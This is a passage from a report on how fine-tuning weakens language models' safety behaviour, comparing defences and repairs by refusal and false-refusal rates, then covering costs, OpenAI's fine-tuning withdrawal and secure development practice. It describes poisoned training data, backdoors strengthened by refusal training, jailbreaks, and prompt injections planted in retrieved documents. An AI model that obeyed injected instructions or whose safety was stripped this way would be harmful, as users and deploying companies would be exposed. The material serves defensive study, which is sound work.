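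When Jung and colleagues used their selection method to train a model on medical questions, its truthfulness score fell by 3.8 points, compared with 6.2 to 8.3 points for other selection methods. Medical accuracy also improved less, by 1.5 points compared with 2.1 to 3.9. The main experiments tested stereotypes, truthfulness and general knowledge, not refusals, so they are only indirect evidence that the method would preserve refusals. The method also protects only the behaviour that the reference prompts cover, and the mathematics behind it assumes a small update.

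### Gentler training settings

Better training settings would be the cheapest defence. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* reports that adjusting the learning rate, batch size and number of steps reduced unsafe responses from 16% to about 5%, with no loss of usefulness. The study counted unsafe responses by matching keywords, a crude measure. It concludes that safety problems "can largely be avoided without specialized interventions".

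They also propose keeping a running average of the weights during training:

new average = η × previous average + (1 − η) × current weights

A larger η makes the average change more slowly. *Optimization-Induced Safety Degradation* (2025), Promptfoo's summary of the study, gives an η of 0.1 to 0.25, a learning rate of 0.00002 or lower, and batches of at least 88 examples.

The learning rate also mattered in other experiments. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.00002 to 0.0002, all three of their models lost much more safety on most tasks. The higher rate also generally gave better task accuracy, so a developer who tunes for accuracy alone will tend to choose the less safe setting.

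A low learning rate is not enough, however. Mistral, which had the weakest safety training of the three, became much less safe even at 0.00002. Seth and colleagues used the same rate, with LoRA and a single pass through the data, on several combinations of model and task. The average refusal rate on seven benchmarks fell in 15 of the 16 combinations. Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate fell by 64.5 percentage points after training on code, but by only 5.6 after training on mathematics. The settings can't explain that difference, because they were the same in every run. Larger batches might have helped, since these held only 16 examples.

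The amount of data also matters. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, LoRA training on 100 harmless examples did far less damage than training on 5,000, so settings that are safe in a small pilot may not be safe on the full dataset.

Fine-tuning on more data doesn't always weaken safety further. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* used examples chosen for their tendency to weaken safety and found that harmfulness peaked at 50 to 100 examples, then declined. The researchers suggest this is because larger selections include more examples with little connection to harm. The study also found the most harm with batches of 10 to 20 examples, so harm may not simply rise or fall with batch size either.

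A lower learning rate is still a sensible first step because it requires no extra data or software. But this evidence is not enough to support the claim that good settings largely solve the problem.

### Constraining the training

Continual learning is the study of how to train a model on one task after another without making it forget the earlier ones. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats safety training as the earlier task. Four of its authors had also worked on the training-settings study a few months before. The team safety-trained a Llama-2 base model on 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it on mathematics, film reviews or code.

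Their most reliable method was Dark Experience Replay (DER). Before fine-tuning, the developer stores some unsafe prompts together with the raw token scores that the safe model gives for them. During fine-tuning, the loss includes a penalty for departing from those scores:

loss = task loss + λ × average of (current scores − stored scores)²

A larger λ gives more weight to the old behaviour. The researchers stored 250 safety examples for 5,000 task examples, and 50 worked almost as well. An older method, Learning without Forgetting (LwF), stores no safety data and instead penalises changes in the model's internal representations of the task examples. The table also includes Lisa, a published defence that trains on safety data. All the figures come from training on mathematics, and those for false refusals come from the runs with 10% harmful data.

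| Method | Attack success, clean data | With 10% harmful data | With 30% harmful data | Accuracy, clean data | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 84.8% | 24.8% | 1.3% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.8% | 22.0% | 14.4% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.7% | 59.9% | 20.4% | 3.0% |
| Lisa | 0% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 19.6% | 18.0% |

DER kept the model safe even when nearly a third of the data was harmful, but the model then refused about one in seven harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. LwF caused few false refusals, but its attack success rate jumped to 55.6% once the harmful share reached 20%. Its rates with 10% harmful data are identical to those with clean data on all three tasks, which suggests a reporting error.

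Protecting individual weights worked badly. Elastic Weight Consolidation penalises changes to the weights that matter most for safety, but attacks still succeeded 44.8% of the time after training on mathematics. Wei and colleagues also got poor results when they froze safety weights. *Safety Anchor* attributes this to redundancy, since a large model can produce the same behaviour through many internal routes, and proposes constraining the last step of the model's computation instead.

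A constraint that limits average damage can succeed and still leave the model less safe on some prompts. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) measures the damage on each prompt by how much the loss on the safe answer rises, and shows that the average can be low even when safety clearly declines on many prompts. For example, if the loss stays the same on 90 prompts and rises by 1 on the other ten, the average rise is only 0.1. But on those ten prompts, the probability of the safe answer falls by a factor of about 2.7, which could take it from 90% to 33%. If all ten concern fraud, a bank that uses the model has a serious problem that the average doesn't show.

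### Adding safety back to finished weights

A developer who already has a weakened model may prefer to repair it. Safety task arithmetic treats safety training as a change in weights that one can copy from one model to another:

safety vector = aligned weights − unaligned weights

repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + α × safety vector

Both reference models must have the same architecture as the fine-tuned one, and α sets the strength of the patch. Suppose one weight is 0.30 in the unaligned model and 0.50 in the aligned one, so its entry in the safety vector is 0.20. If fine-tuning has left the weight at 0.35, a patch with α = 0.2 moves it to 0.39. A full-strength patch (α = 1) moves it to 0.55, past the aligned value, because the fine-tuned model had kept some of the change from alignment.

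*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) reports that extending the weight change from safety fine-tuning beyond its original length made a weakly safety-trained model more resistant to jailbreaks, while it still responded well to safe requests.

Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The model's refusal rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began to answer questions such as how to make illegal substances. Its accuracy on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, hardly changed, so a test of medical knowledge alone would have missed the problem. The researchers then tried three patches, each tuned separately.

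| Model | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | MedMCQA accuracy | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% | – |
| After fine-tuning | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% | – |
| Task arithmetic, α = 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% | 2.9 seconds |
| RESTA, α = 0.3 | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% | 16.6 seconds |
| SafeMerge | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% | 4.3 seconds |

Task arithmetic took about three seconds to recover roughly half of the refusals lost on HarmBench. In a separate run at full strength, the same method left the model with a refusal rate of 13.5% and a medical accuracy of 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The repair times exclude the work of finding a good α, which requires testing both safety and medical ability at each setting.

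SafeMerge checks how well each layer of the model aligns with the direction of safety training, and mixes the fine-tuned weights with safer ones only where the alignment is poor. Here it matched task arithmetic on HarmBench and did better on the other two tests. The repaired model still failed to refuse 28% of the HarmBench requests, compared with 13% before fine-tuning. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences in medical accuracy mean little. RESTA, another form of weight arithmetic, left the model worse on AdvBench than no repair did.

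### Projecting the adapter

SafeLoRA also compares an aligned model with an unaligned one, but it edits only the LoRA adapter. For each weight matrix that the adapter changes, it works as follows:

1. Subtract the unaligned weights from the aligned weights. The result defines the safety subspace, the set of directions in which safety training moved the matrix.
2. Project the adapter's update BA onto this subspace, which keeps the part of the update along those directions and drops the rest.
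3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the original update and its projection.
4. If the similarity is below a chosen threshold, replace the update with the projection. Otherwise, leave the update as it is.

Suppose the safety subspace is the horizontal axis of a plane and the update is (3, 4). Its projection onto the axis is (3, 0), and the similarity between the two is 0.6. If the threshold is 0.7, SafeLoRA replaces the update with its projection, which removes the vertical component, including any part that helped with the task. It leaves the update unchanged if the threshold is 0.5. The method needs no data or further training.

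Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA independently. After ordinary LoRA training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 68.5%, and 6.9% of its answers to safety prompts were harmful. The safest SafeLoRA version cut the harmful share to 2.5%, but its accuracy was only 49.7%. The most accurate version scored 67.8%, with 3.2% of answers harmful. With Qwen3-4B, SafeLoRA improved both accuracy and safety on the same task. With Qwen3-8B trained on science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA version was slightly less accurate than ordinary LoRA and gave more harmful answers, 9.7% compared with 5.7%.

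SafeLoRA did worse when the training data was poisoned. In Alssum and colleagues' experiments with 10% harmful examples, attacks succeeded 72.4% of the time after training on film reviews with SafeLoRA, compared with 78.3% with no defence. This may be because the directions of safety training overlap with those of other behaviour, as Ponkshe and colleagues found. A projection that keeps the safety directions may therefore also keep much of what the poisoned examples taught.

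### Strengthening the refusal direction

Another repair method builds on Arditi and colleagues' discovery of a refusal direction. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, call their method SPECTRA. It takes the refusal direction r from the starting model and uses it to change a weight matrix W in the fine-tuned one:

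W' = W + α r rᵀ Π W

The matrix Π keeps only the part of the layer's output that is most active on harmful prompts. If the layer used to produce the output h, it now produces

h' = h + α (rᵀ Π h) r

The number in brackets measures how strongly the current prompt activates the part of the output along r. If r has length one, α is 0.5 and a harmful prompt gives a value of 4, the layer adds 2 units of refusal. For a harmless prompt with a value of 0.1, it adds only 0.05. The patch therefore acts mainly on harmful requests and needs no separate classifier to detect them. Because it amplifies an existing signal, it should have little effect on a request that the model no longer represents as harmful.

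Chhabra and colleagues repaired five publicly available medical, legal and financial models. The largest gains came with a financial version of Gemma 2, whose attack success rate on finance-specific harmful requests fell from 71.8% to 7.0%. The rate for a financial version of Llama 2 fell only from 62% to 47% under an attack that uses gradients to find a jailbreak, and did not change under two other attacks. Before the repair, all three Llama models refused every general harmful request made without a jailbreak, so their gains came on jailbreaks and on harmful requests from their own fields. The method needs no retraining, but it does need tuning and testing, because the researchers had to choose α and the size of the harmful subspace separately for each model.

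They then compared false refusals on 1,000 ordinary instructions. SPECTRA raised the rate by 0.2 percentage points on average, and SafeMerge raised it by 15.0. This matters for the clinical case, where Seth and colleagues preferred SafeMerge but did not report false refusals. If SafeMerge made a clinical assistant refuse one in seven ordinary requests, it would be hard to consider the assistant repaired. However, Chhabra and colleagues were testing their own method against competitors, and a different SafeMerge threshold might have produced fewer false refusals.

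### Unlearning

Unlearning trains the finished model away from harmful answers. The developer supplies a forget set of answers that the model should stop giving and a retain set of behaviour to preserve. In its simplest form, the quantity to minimise is

loss = loss on the retain set − loss on the forget set

The minus sign makes the harmful answers less likely. But the loss on the forget set has no upper limit, so training can keep lowering the total loss by pushing the model towards nonsense. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) avoids much of this problem by treating the harmful answers as the rejected half of a preference pair.

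The table shows SafeTune's average refusal rates on its seven benchmarks for NPO, task arithmetic and a constrained-training method called SafeGrad.

| Model and task | Original | Fine-tuned | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
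| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Task arithmetic was enough to repair mild damage, while the slower methods did better on severe damage. But most of the repaired models refused more often than the originals, so the repairs had not restored their original behaviour. A model that refused everything would score 100% on safety, so SafeTune measures false refusals separately, and developers need both figures to judge a repair. They also need to test the model's abilities, because one method, SCRUB, reduced a model's accuracy in mathematics to zero.

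Unlearning also requires someone to specify the harm in advance, and it may suppress a behaviour without removing it. Seth and colleagues cite work by Łucki and colleagues in which light fine-tuning brought back unlearned hazardous behaviour. A developer who updates a model monthly could undo the repair at the next update. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* describes a method that also raises the loss on harmful inputs, but uses the curvature of the loss to preserve performance on the task. The paper argues that ordinary fine-tuning moves safety behaviour to less influential parts of the model instead of erasing it, so a repair might restore it.

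### Steering at run time

Steering changes a model's activations as it generates text, without changing its weights. For instance, a developer can add a refusal direction, found by comparing the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Anyone who copies the weights without the steering software gets the unrepaired model.

Seth and colleagues tested a model that advises on loans, which they had fine-tuned on 1,035 lending decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts that pressed it to break fair-lending rules, it stopped refusing altogether, and 95.8% of its answers used protected attributes such as sex or religion to justify a decision, up from 66.7% before fine-tuning.

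Strong steering in the late layers badly damaged the model's usefulness, so the researchers patched the weights first and then steered gently in the early layers. The refusal rate on the fair-lending prompts returned to its original 8.3%, and the quality of the lending decisions held up. The researchers say this closed the remaining gap, but that overstates the result, because protected attributes still appeared in 83.3% of answers, more than before fine-tuning. All the fair-lending percentages match whole numbers out of 24, so the test may have used only 24 prompts, in which case 8.3% would be two refusals.

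Steering usually increases false refusals. In Chhabra and colleagues' comparison, simply adding a refusal direction to the activations raised false refusals by 94 percentage points on average, which made the models useless. Steering only when the prompt looks harmful still raised them by about 62 points.

### Why no method is clearly best

The evidence on Lisa conflicts. Alssum and colleagues found it among the strongest defences, with an attack success rate of 1.8% on poisoned mathematics data. But in SafeTune's tests, Lisa was one of seven constrained-training methods that barely improved on undefended fine-tuning and failed to transfer across model families. Another was the method from *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025). That paper includes a mathematical argument that the method's updates approximately follow the gradient of a safety measure, but this evidently doesn't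 guarantee a useful effect on a different model.

Researchers usually test a defence on a model they have weakened themselves, with their own choice of settings, prompts and judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that the original tests of SafeLoRA and a rival, SaLoRA, differed in nearly all of these, including which layers the adapters changed. Fraser and colleagues note that researchers run most experiments only once because of their cost. Together with the faults in safety measurement described earlier, these problems make a difference of a few points between two papers almost useless for judging which method is better.

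SafeTune removes some of these differences, but its results come from one training recipe and one random seed. Its methods also start from different models, since SafeGrad repeats the fine-tuning from the original model while task arithmetic and NPO work on the damaged one. Seth and colleagues therefore do not rank the types of defence, and suggest starting with what the developer's access allows. A team that still has its training data can repeat the fine-tuning with a constraint. A team with only the finished weights and suitable reference models can first try a patch that needs little compute, then turn to SafeLoRA or unlearning if the patch fails its tests.

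A defence built for one stage can also fail against a problem that entered at another. SafeLoRA did little against poisoned film-review data. When Li and colleagues trained backdoored models on refusals, the backdoor became slightly stronger in one of them. A patch that moves a model closer to its starting model will also restore that model's faults, including any backdoor. SafeTune's experiments did not cover prompt injection through documents or jailbreaks spread over several messages, so its refusal rates don't show whether a repaired assistant would obey an instruction hidden in an email.

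## What a fine-tuned model costs to build and maintain

A short fine-tuning run now costs a few dollars, and some repairs to the fine-tuned model take seconds. Preparing the data, testing the model and running it cost far more, and a company has to repeat much of that work whenever it switches to a new base model.

### The price of a training run

Hosted services charge for training by the token. A company that makes three training passes over 5,000 examples averaging 500 tokens each pays for 7.5 million tokens. The table shows the cost of that job at the November 2026 prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*. Thinking Machines trains LoRA adapters on open-weight models.

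| Starting model | Provider | Price per million tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Thinking Machines | $0.40 | $3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Thinking Machines | $1.46 | $11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | OpenAI | $5.00 | $38 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | $25.00 | $188 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | Thinking Machines | $32.00 | $240 |

Some providers count more tokens than the customer might expect. The formula in Together AI's *Pricing* includes the validation data, which the customer holds back from training to check progress:

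tokens billed = passes × training tokens + evaluations × validation tokens

If the customer turns off packing, which combines short examples into longer sequences, Together AI counts every example at the maximum length. With a maximum of 8,192 tokens, the 5,000 examples would count as about 41 million tokens per pass instead of 2.5 million. Three passes would still cost only about $180 at $1.46 per million tokens.

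### What Thomson Reuters spent

In August 2026, Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, launched Thomson, a model for professional work that it built from an open-weight Qwen model. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports an interview with the company's chief technology officer, Joel Hron. He estimated that the whole two-year effort cost roughly $40 million, including people and infrastructure. The final training run cost less than $450,000 in computing, about 1% of that total.

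According to the company's technical report, *Thomson*, by Chen, Parker and colleagues, the $450,000 covers three weeks of GPU time. The team had at most 368 NVIDIA B200 chips at any time. If all 368 ran throughout, the price was about $2.40 per chip-hour. The $40 million also covers domain experts, outside vendors and earlier experiments.

Most of that money went on research and infrastructure that the company can reuse, so a second model should cost much less. Thomson is also far larger than a typical fine-tune. The team updated all 397 billion of the model's weights, and the training included a mixture of 200 billion tokens. The 1% figure is therefore a poor basis for estimating the cost of another project, but it does show that a project's total cost may be hard to judge from its computing bill.

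Much of the remaining work required expensive experts. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) describes senior lawyers who worked full-time for months to list what a correct answer to a hard legal question must contain. Other lawyers spent thousands of hours choosing between the model's answers. But experts often disagree. In one legal benchmark that Kardos-Nyheim cites, three experts scored the same answers out of ten, and their scores typically differed by nearly two points. The company had to keep measuring how much its experts agreed so that it didn't train the model on incompatible standards.

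Thomson Reuters had tried cheaper methods first. Lorica reports that simple LoRA fine-tuning improved the targeted tasks but damaged the model's other abilities. The expensive version did not improve everything either, according to the safety scores in the technical report, where higher is better. Snowdon is an intermediate model that Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London's joint laboratory trained to change Qwen's values.

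| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |
| Adversarial testing | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |
| Average | 71.4 | 68.7 | 83.6 |

Thomson's average is 12 points higher than Qwen's, but only because of the large gain in political neutrality. Thomson did worse than Qwen on the other two tests. The adversarial testing score also fell by 17 points at the intermediate stage, Snowdon, before mostly recovering, so a team that had stopped there would have had a considerably weaker model.

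### The work that recurs

A fine-tuned model starts to become outdated when a better starting model appears. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters changed its starting model close to half a dozen times during the project. Kardos-Nyheim expects it to keep doing so. According to Lorica, C3 AI, which sells AI software to businesses, has repeated its own process across five generations as stronger open models have come out.

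Neither company can simply move its old weight changes to the new model. An adapter adjusts the old model's matrices, and a new model's matrices have different values and often different dimensions. Each company can reuse its data, but it has to train and test again. The table lists this recurring work, with invented but plausible costs for one small model.

| Work | What it involves | Assumed cost |
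|---|---|---|
| Data | Checking rights, removing personal details, correcting old examples | $3,000 per build |
| Training | Five runs at $11 each, to compare settings | $55 per build |
| Capability tests | Checking the task and everything else that the model must still do | $2,000 per build |
| Security tests | Harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and leaks | $5,000 per build |
| Repair | Fixing what the tests find, then testing again | $1,500 per build |
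| Hosting | One rented chip at $3 an hour | $2,190 a month |
| Monitoring | Reviewing logs, complaints and unusual requests | $800 a month |

The capability tests need to cover more than the new task. Kardos-Nyheim cites research by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan which found that the main thing a model loses in specialised training is its ability to follow instructions. This loss affects security as well as quality, because developers usually give the model its safety rules as instructions.

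The cost of security testing is probably the easiest to underestimate, because a thorough comparison can require hundreds of thousands of answers. Someone also has to check the systems around the model. Hron told reporters that Thomson Reuters had hired several outside firms to examine Thomson's hosting, serving and security controls.

Hosting can cost money even when nobody uses the model. Together AI bills by the minute for a dedicated endpoint, a server reserved for one customer, regardless of how many requests it receives. At the assumed $3 an hour, four hours of hosting would cost more than an $11 training run.

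### How the cost multiplies

Many companies want several variants of a model, such as one for each department or language. If a company has V variants and builds each one R times a year, its annual cost is

annual cost = F + V × [R × (d + t + c + s + r) + 12 × (h + m)]

F is the cost of anything the variants share, such as test sets and the software that runs them. For each build, d is the cost of data, t of training, c of capability tests, s of security tests and r of repair. Each month, hosting costs h and monitoring costs m.

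Suppose an insurer has four variants, moves each to a new starting model twice a year, and spends $40,000 a year on shared tools and test sets. With the costs assumed above:

1. One build costs $3,000 + $55 + $2,000 + $5,000 + $1,500 = $11,555.
2. Eight builds cost $92,440.
3. Hosting and monitoring four variants for a year costs $143,520.
4. With the shared costs, the total is $275,960.

Training accounts for $440 of this, or about 0.16%. If the insurer doubles both the number of variants and the number of builds per variant, it pays for 32 builds instead of eight. The total rises to $696,800, of which training is still only $1,760.

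Training is so cheap that even large errors in these amounts would not change the result much. Hosting would cost less if the insurer ran several adapters on one shared copy of the starting model. Automated tests would be cheaper to repeat than tests that need human reviewers.

The insurer could save $40,000 a year by skipping the security tests, and customers would probably notice no difference until something went wrong. It could instead save $46,220 by rebuilding once a year, but it would then spend longer on an older starting model. Attackers have had more time to find jailbreaks for an older model, and a fine-tuned model keeps some of its starting model's susceptibility to them. A company that budgets only for training will eventually have to make one of these cuts.

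### OpenAI's withdrawal of fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes on a hosted service may not be able to choose when it rebuilds. OpenAI's deprecation page sets out how the company is ending self-serve fine-tuning:

- On 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the ability to start.
- On 2 July, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost the ability to train new ones.
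- On 14 October, OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini version of each.
- On 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will lose the ability to start new training jobs.
- On 14 January 2027, those four models will shut down, along with every fine-tuned version of them.

The last two dates are eight days apart. OpenAI's price list includes fine-tuning only for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, so a customer who trains a model just before the deadline can use it for about a week.

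OpenAI gave customers more warning about training than about the shutdown of their existing models. Its general policy is to give at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for a specialised variant, unless safety or compliance requires it to act faster. The October announcement gave three months, which is not long for a company with several variants to choose a replacement, rebuild and test everything.

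OpenAI told customers in an email that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). Falling prices support the claim about cost. GPT-6 Luna, the replacement OpenAI recommends, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*), while a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini costs $0.80 and $3.20.

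For a million requests, each with 1,000 tokens of input and 200 of output, the fine-tuned model costs $1,440 and Luna costs $200. Luna will probably need a longer prompt, since the customer has to explain what the fine-tuned model learned in training. But the prompt could grow to about 13,400 tokens before Luna became more expensive, provided its answers were no longer than the fine-tuned model's. This comparison covers only the running cost, and a customer would still have to find out whether Luna does the job as well.

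### What an affected customer can do

Customers almost certainly won't be able to fine-tune the replacement itself. Luna isn't on OpenAI's list of models for fine-tuning. The larger model in the same family also lacks the feature, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* doesn't list fine-tuning among the supported features of Luna's predecessor. Even if OpenAI added fine-tuning to Luna now, self-serve customers could use it only until 6 January.

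A customer who wants to keep the same fine-tuned model after a shutdown can ask OpenAI's sales team for dedicated capacity. OpenAI offers this only "in some cases", so customers can't count on it.

Customers can also retrain their models on Microsoft's cloud service, Foundry, which supports these models for longer. In February, davevoutila (2026) set out Microsoft's plans in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o will run until 31 March 2027, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 will run for a year after training on that model ends. New customers had to join by 31 March 2026 to train GPT-4o, so a customer who first looked for an alternative after OpenAI's notice in May was too late for that model.

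Sawers reported in May that Google still offered managed fine-tuning for Gemini, and Amazon for Anthropic's Claude. Moving to a different model means repeating all the tests. Retraining GPT-4.1 on Microsoft's service with the same data also means repeating them, because a new training run can produce different safety behaviour. Fraser and colleagues found such differences when they changed only the random seed.

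### Services for open-weight models

While OpenAI withdraws, other companies are expanding services for models with public weights. Together AI announced a service in *Together Post-Training* that lets customers write their own training procedure for models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi, using supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Lorica describes how Cursor, Cisco, ByteDance and others train their own specialised models. Cursor built its coding model on Kimi K2.5, and Cisco built a security model on Llama 3.1.

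Most companies, however, may not want to train models. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes tools for monitoring AI, who says that a small group of companies with specialist teams trains more than ever, while everyone else works on the prompts, tools and tests around a model. The companies Lorica discusses mostly belong to that small group.

Services for open-weight models also retire them. Thinking Machines withdrew 19 models on one day in June 2026, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which many of the safety experiments described above used. It withdrew Kimi K2.5 in July. But the original weights remain public, so a customer who has kept copies of the weights and the adapter can run the fine-tuned model elsewhere. When OpenAI retires a model, its customers are left with only their training data and test results.

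A company that trains an open-weight model on its own machines has to do the data screening and safety testing that OpenAI and Microsoft do for their customers. It must also protect the weights and keep the serving software up to date. This work will use up some of the money saved on training.

### Prompting and retrieval

Most companies can try prompting and retrieval before they change any weights. With prompting, the developer puts instructions and examples into the model's input. Retrieval searches the company's documents for relevant passages and adds them to the input. Because neither method changes the weights, the maker's safety evaluation of them still applies, and moving to a new model requires no training. The company does have to test the new model, because it may respond differently to the same prompt.

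Both methods have security problems of their own. Anyone who can edit a document the system retrieves may be able to plant a prompt injection in it. A poorly designed search may show one employee another's confidential file. Long prompts also tempt developers to include secrets that a user could extract.

Some of these problems are easier to correct than a fault in the weights. If a document contains an injection or somebody's personal details, the company can delete the document so that the search no longer returns it. Ordinary software can also check whether a user has permission to read a file before the model sees it. Once a model has learned a patient's name in training, the company has no equivalent way to remove the name or limit who can ask for it.

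Fine-tuning rarely removes the need for retrieval, since facts change and a model can't cite a document it doesn't have. Thomson, for instance, uses the company's search tools. A fine-tuned model that reads documents is exposed to prompt injections in them, and its training may have made it more likely to obey those injections. Adding fine-tuning to such a system usually adds a security risk without removing the existing ones.

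### When fine-tuning is worth the cost

The best reason to accept that risk is that the alternatives were too inaccurate or too slow in C3 AI's own tests. The company's software uses a proprietary system of data types that hardly appears in public text. Lorica reports that models given this information through retrieval alone passed only 11% of the company's internal coding tests. Adding agents and tools raised this to around 60%, but each response then took about two minutes.

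Thomson's results are more mixed. Thomson Reuters (2026) argued at the launch that training improves a model in ways that access to the right content does not. Chen and colleagues gave Thomson and the original Qwen model the same tools, so their scores are a fair test of this claim. On legal research, Thomson scored 88.9 and Qwen 87.3, so the training added very little. On a benchmark of legal work by AI agents, however, Thomson scored 85.7 and Qwen 70.6. The same fine-tune could therefore be worth having for only some of a company's products.

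Thomson Reuters seems to have reached a similar conclusion. Its legal assistant, CoCounsel, sends only 5–10% of its computing work to its Thomson model, mainly the analysis of large collections of contracts, according to Lorica. Commercial models do most of the rest. Restricting the Thomson model to one kind of work also limits how many behaviours the company has to test.

High volume can justify fine-tuning too. In 2024 OpenAI reported that the job site Indeed had shortened its prompts by 80% by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo. This let Indeed go from sending fewer than a million messages to job seekers each month to sending about 20 million.

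One of the insurer's variants costs $58,990 a year, or $68,990 with its share of the common costs, which is about $5,750 a month. Luna costs $600 per million requests with a 5,000-token prompt and 200-token answers. The fine-tuned model would therefore have to handle roughly 9.6 million requests a month to be cheaper. The true threshold is lower, because a prompted model also needs tests and monitoring, but few internal assistants receive close to that many requests. The threshold rises whenever general models get cheaper, and Luna costs about half as much as its predecessor, which cost $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens.

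A company may also pay more to avoid depending on a supplier. Part of Thomson Reuters's purpose was to control the model and its release schedule. OpenAI's customers now have a practical reason to value that control, although a business with one small classifier might reasonably decide that an occasional forced migration costs less than a team to run its own model.

Whichever reason applies, the company needs good tests before it starts. OpenAI tells customers in its fine-tuning guide to set up evaluations before paying for fine-tuning. The tests will show whether prompting is already good enough, in which case the company can avoid the cost of fine-tuning. Otherwise, it can reuse the tests on every later build.

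## Where fine-tuning fits in a secure development process

Companies that write software usually have a process for changing it safely. Someone proposes a change, a colleague reviews it, tests run, and an authorised person approves the release. A fine-tune can go through the same stages, but reviewers can't read the change itself, so the process relies more on tests and records.

### How a change to weights differs from a change to code

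Suppose an insurer finds that its claims software accepts negative amounts. A programmer adds a line that rejects them, and a reviewer can read the line to see what it does. If the line causes trouble, someone can delete it. Earlier tests of unrelated parts of the software remain valid.

Now suppose the insurer's fine-tuned model follows instructions hidden in customers' letters. The insurer can't fix this by correcting a line of code, because no line contains the fault. It can retrain the model or patch its weights, but either may change the model's answers on unrelated subjects, as fine-tuning did in the insecure-code experiments. Comparing the old and new weights gives millions of numbers, which current tools can only partly interpret. Earlier test results are therefore out of date, which is why MITRE advises retesting after every update to the weights.

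A training run is also harder to repeat than a software build. Compiling the same source code with the same tools usually gives an equivalent program, whereas changing only the random seed of a training run can noticeably change how often the model complies with harmful requests. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that developers can't fully track everything that goes into the final weights. It recommends applying normal secure practices wherever possible and documenting the parts they don't cover. A team can keep its training script under version control, but it should also store the finished weights, because it may not be able to reproduce them exactly.

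### The official guidance

SP 800-218A, written by Booth and colleagues for NIST, the US standards institute, adds tasks for AI models, including fine-tuned ones, to NIST's general framework for secure software. The guidance is voluntary. Each task has a suggested priority of high, medium or low, which organisations can change. The guidance covers responding to vulnerabilities after release, but leaves out most of the work of deploying and running an AI system.

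*AI Data Security* (2025) covers more of a system's life cycle but concentrates on data. The US National Security Agency wrote it with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

Three other publications help a team list the attacks it should consider. NIST's AI 100-2 classifies attacks on machine learning by stage and by the attacker's goals and capabilities. MITRE's ATLAS is a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, including poisoning training data and compromising suppliers. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a *Top 10 for LLM Applications*. Its 2025 edition lists LoRA adapters among the supply-chain risks and recommends file hashes, signatures and component inventories.

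Booth and colleagues link their tasks to the 2023 edition of the OWASP list, which numbers its entries differently from the 2025 edition, so a team that looks up those numbers in the newer list will find the wrong entries. Training data poisoning was LLM03 in 2023 and is now part of LLM04, which also covers model poisoning. The supply chain moved from LLM05 to LLM03.

### One fine-tune from proposal to retirement

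Suppose the insurer wants to fine-tune an open-weight model to draft replies to claims letters. The table shows what the insurer should do at each step. NIST recommends defining roles for the whole process but leaves the job titles to each organisation, so the last column shows one workable arrangement.

| Step | Check | Record | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Whether prompting is good enough, and what harm a bad reply could do | Risk assessment, with criteria for release and for stopping | Product owner |
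| Starting model and adapters | Signatures, origin, scans and baseline tests | Inventory entry with file hashes | Security engineer |
| Data | Origin, signs of poisoning, personal details | Signed dataset, with a list of items of unknown origin | Data lead |
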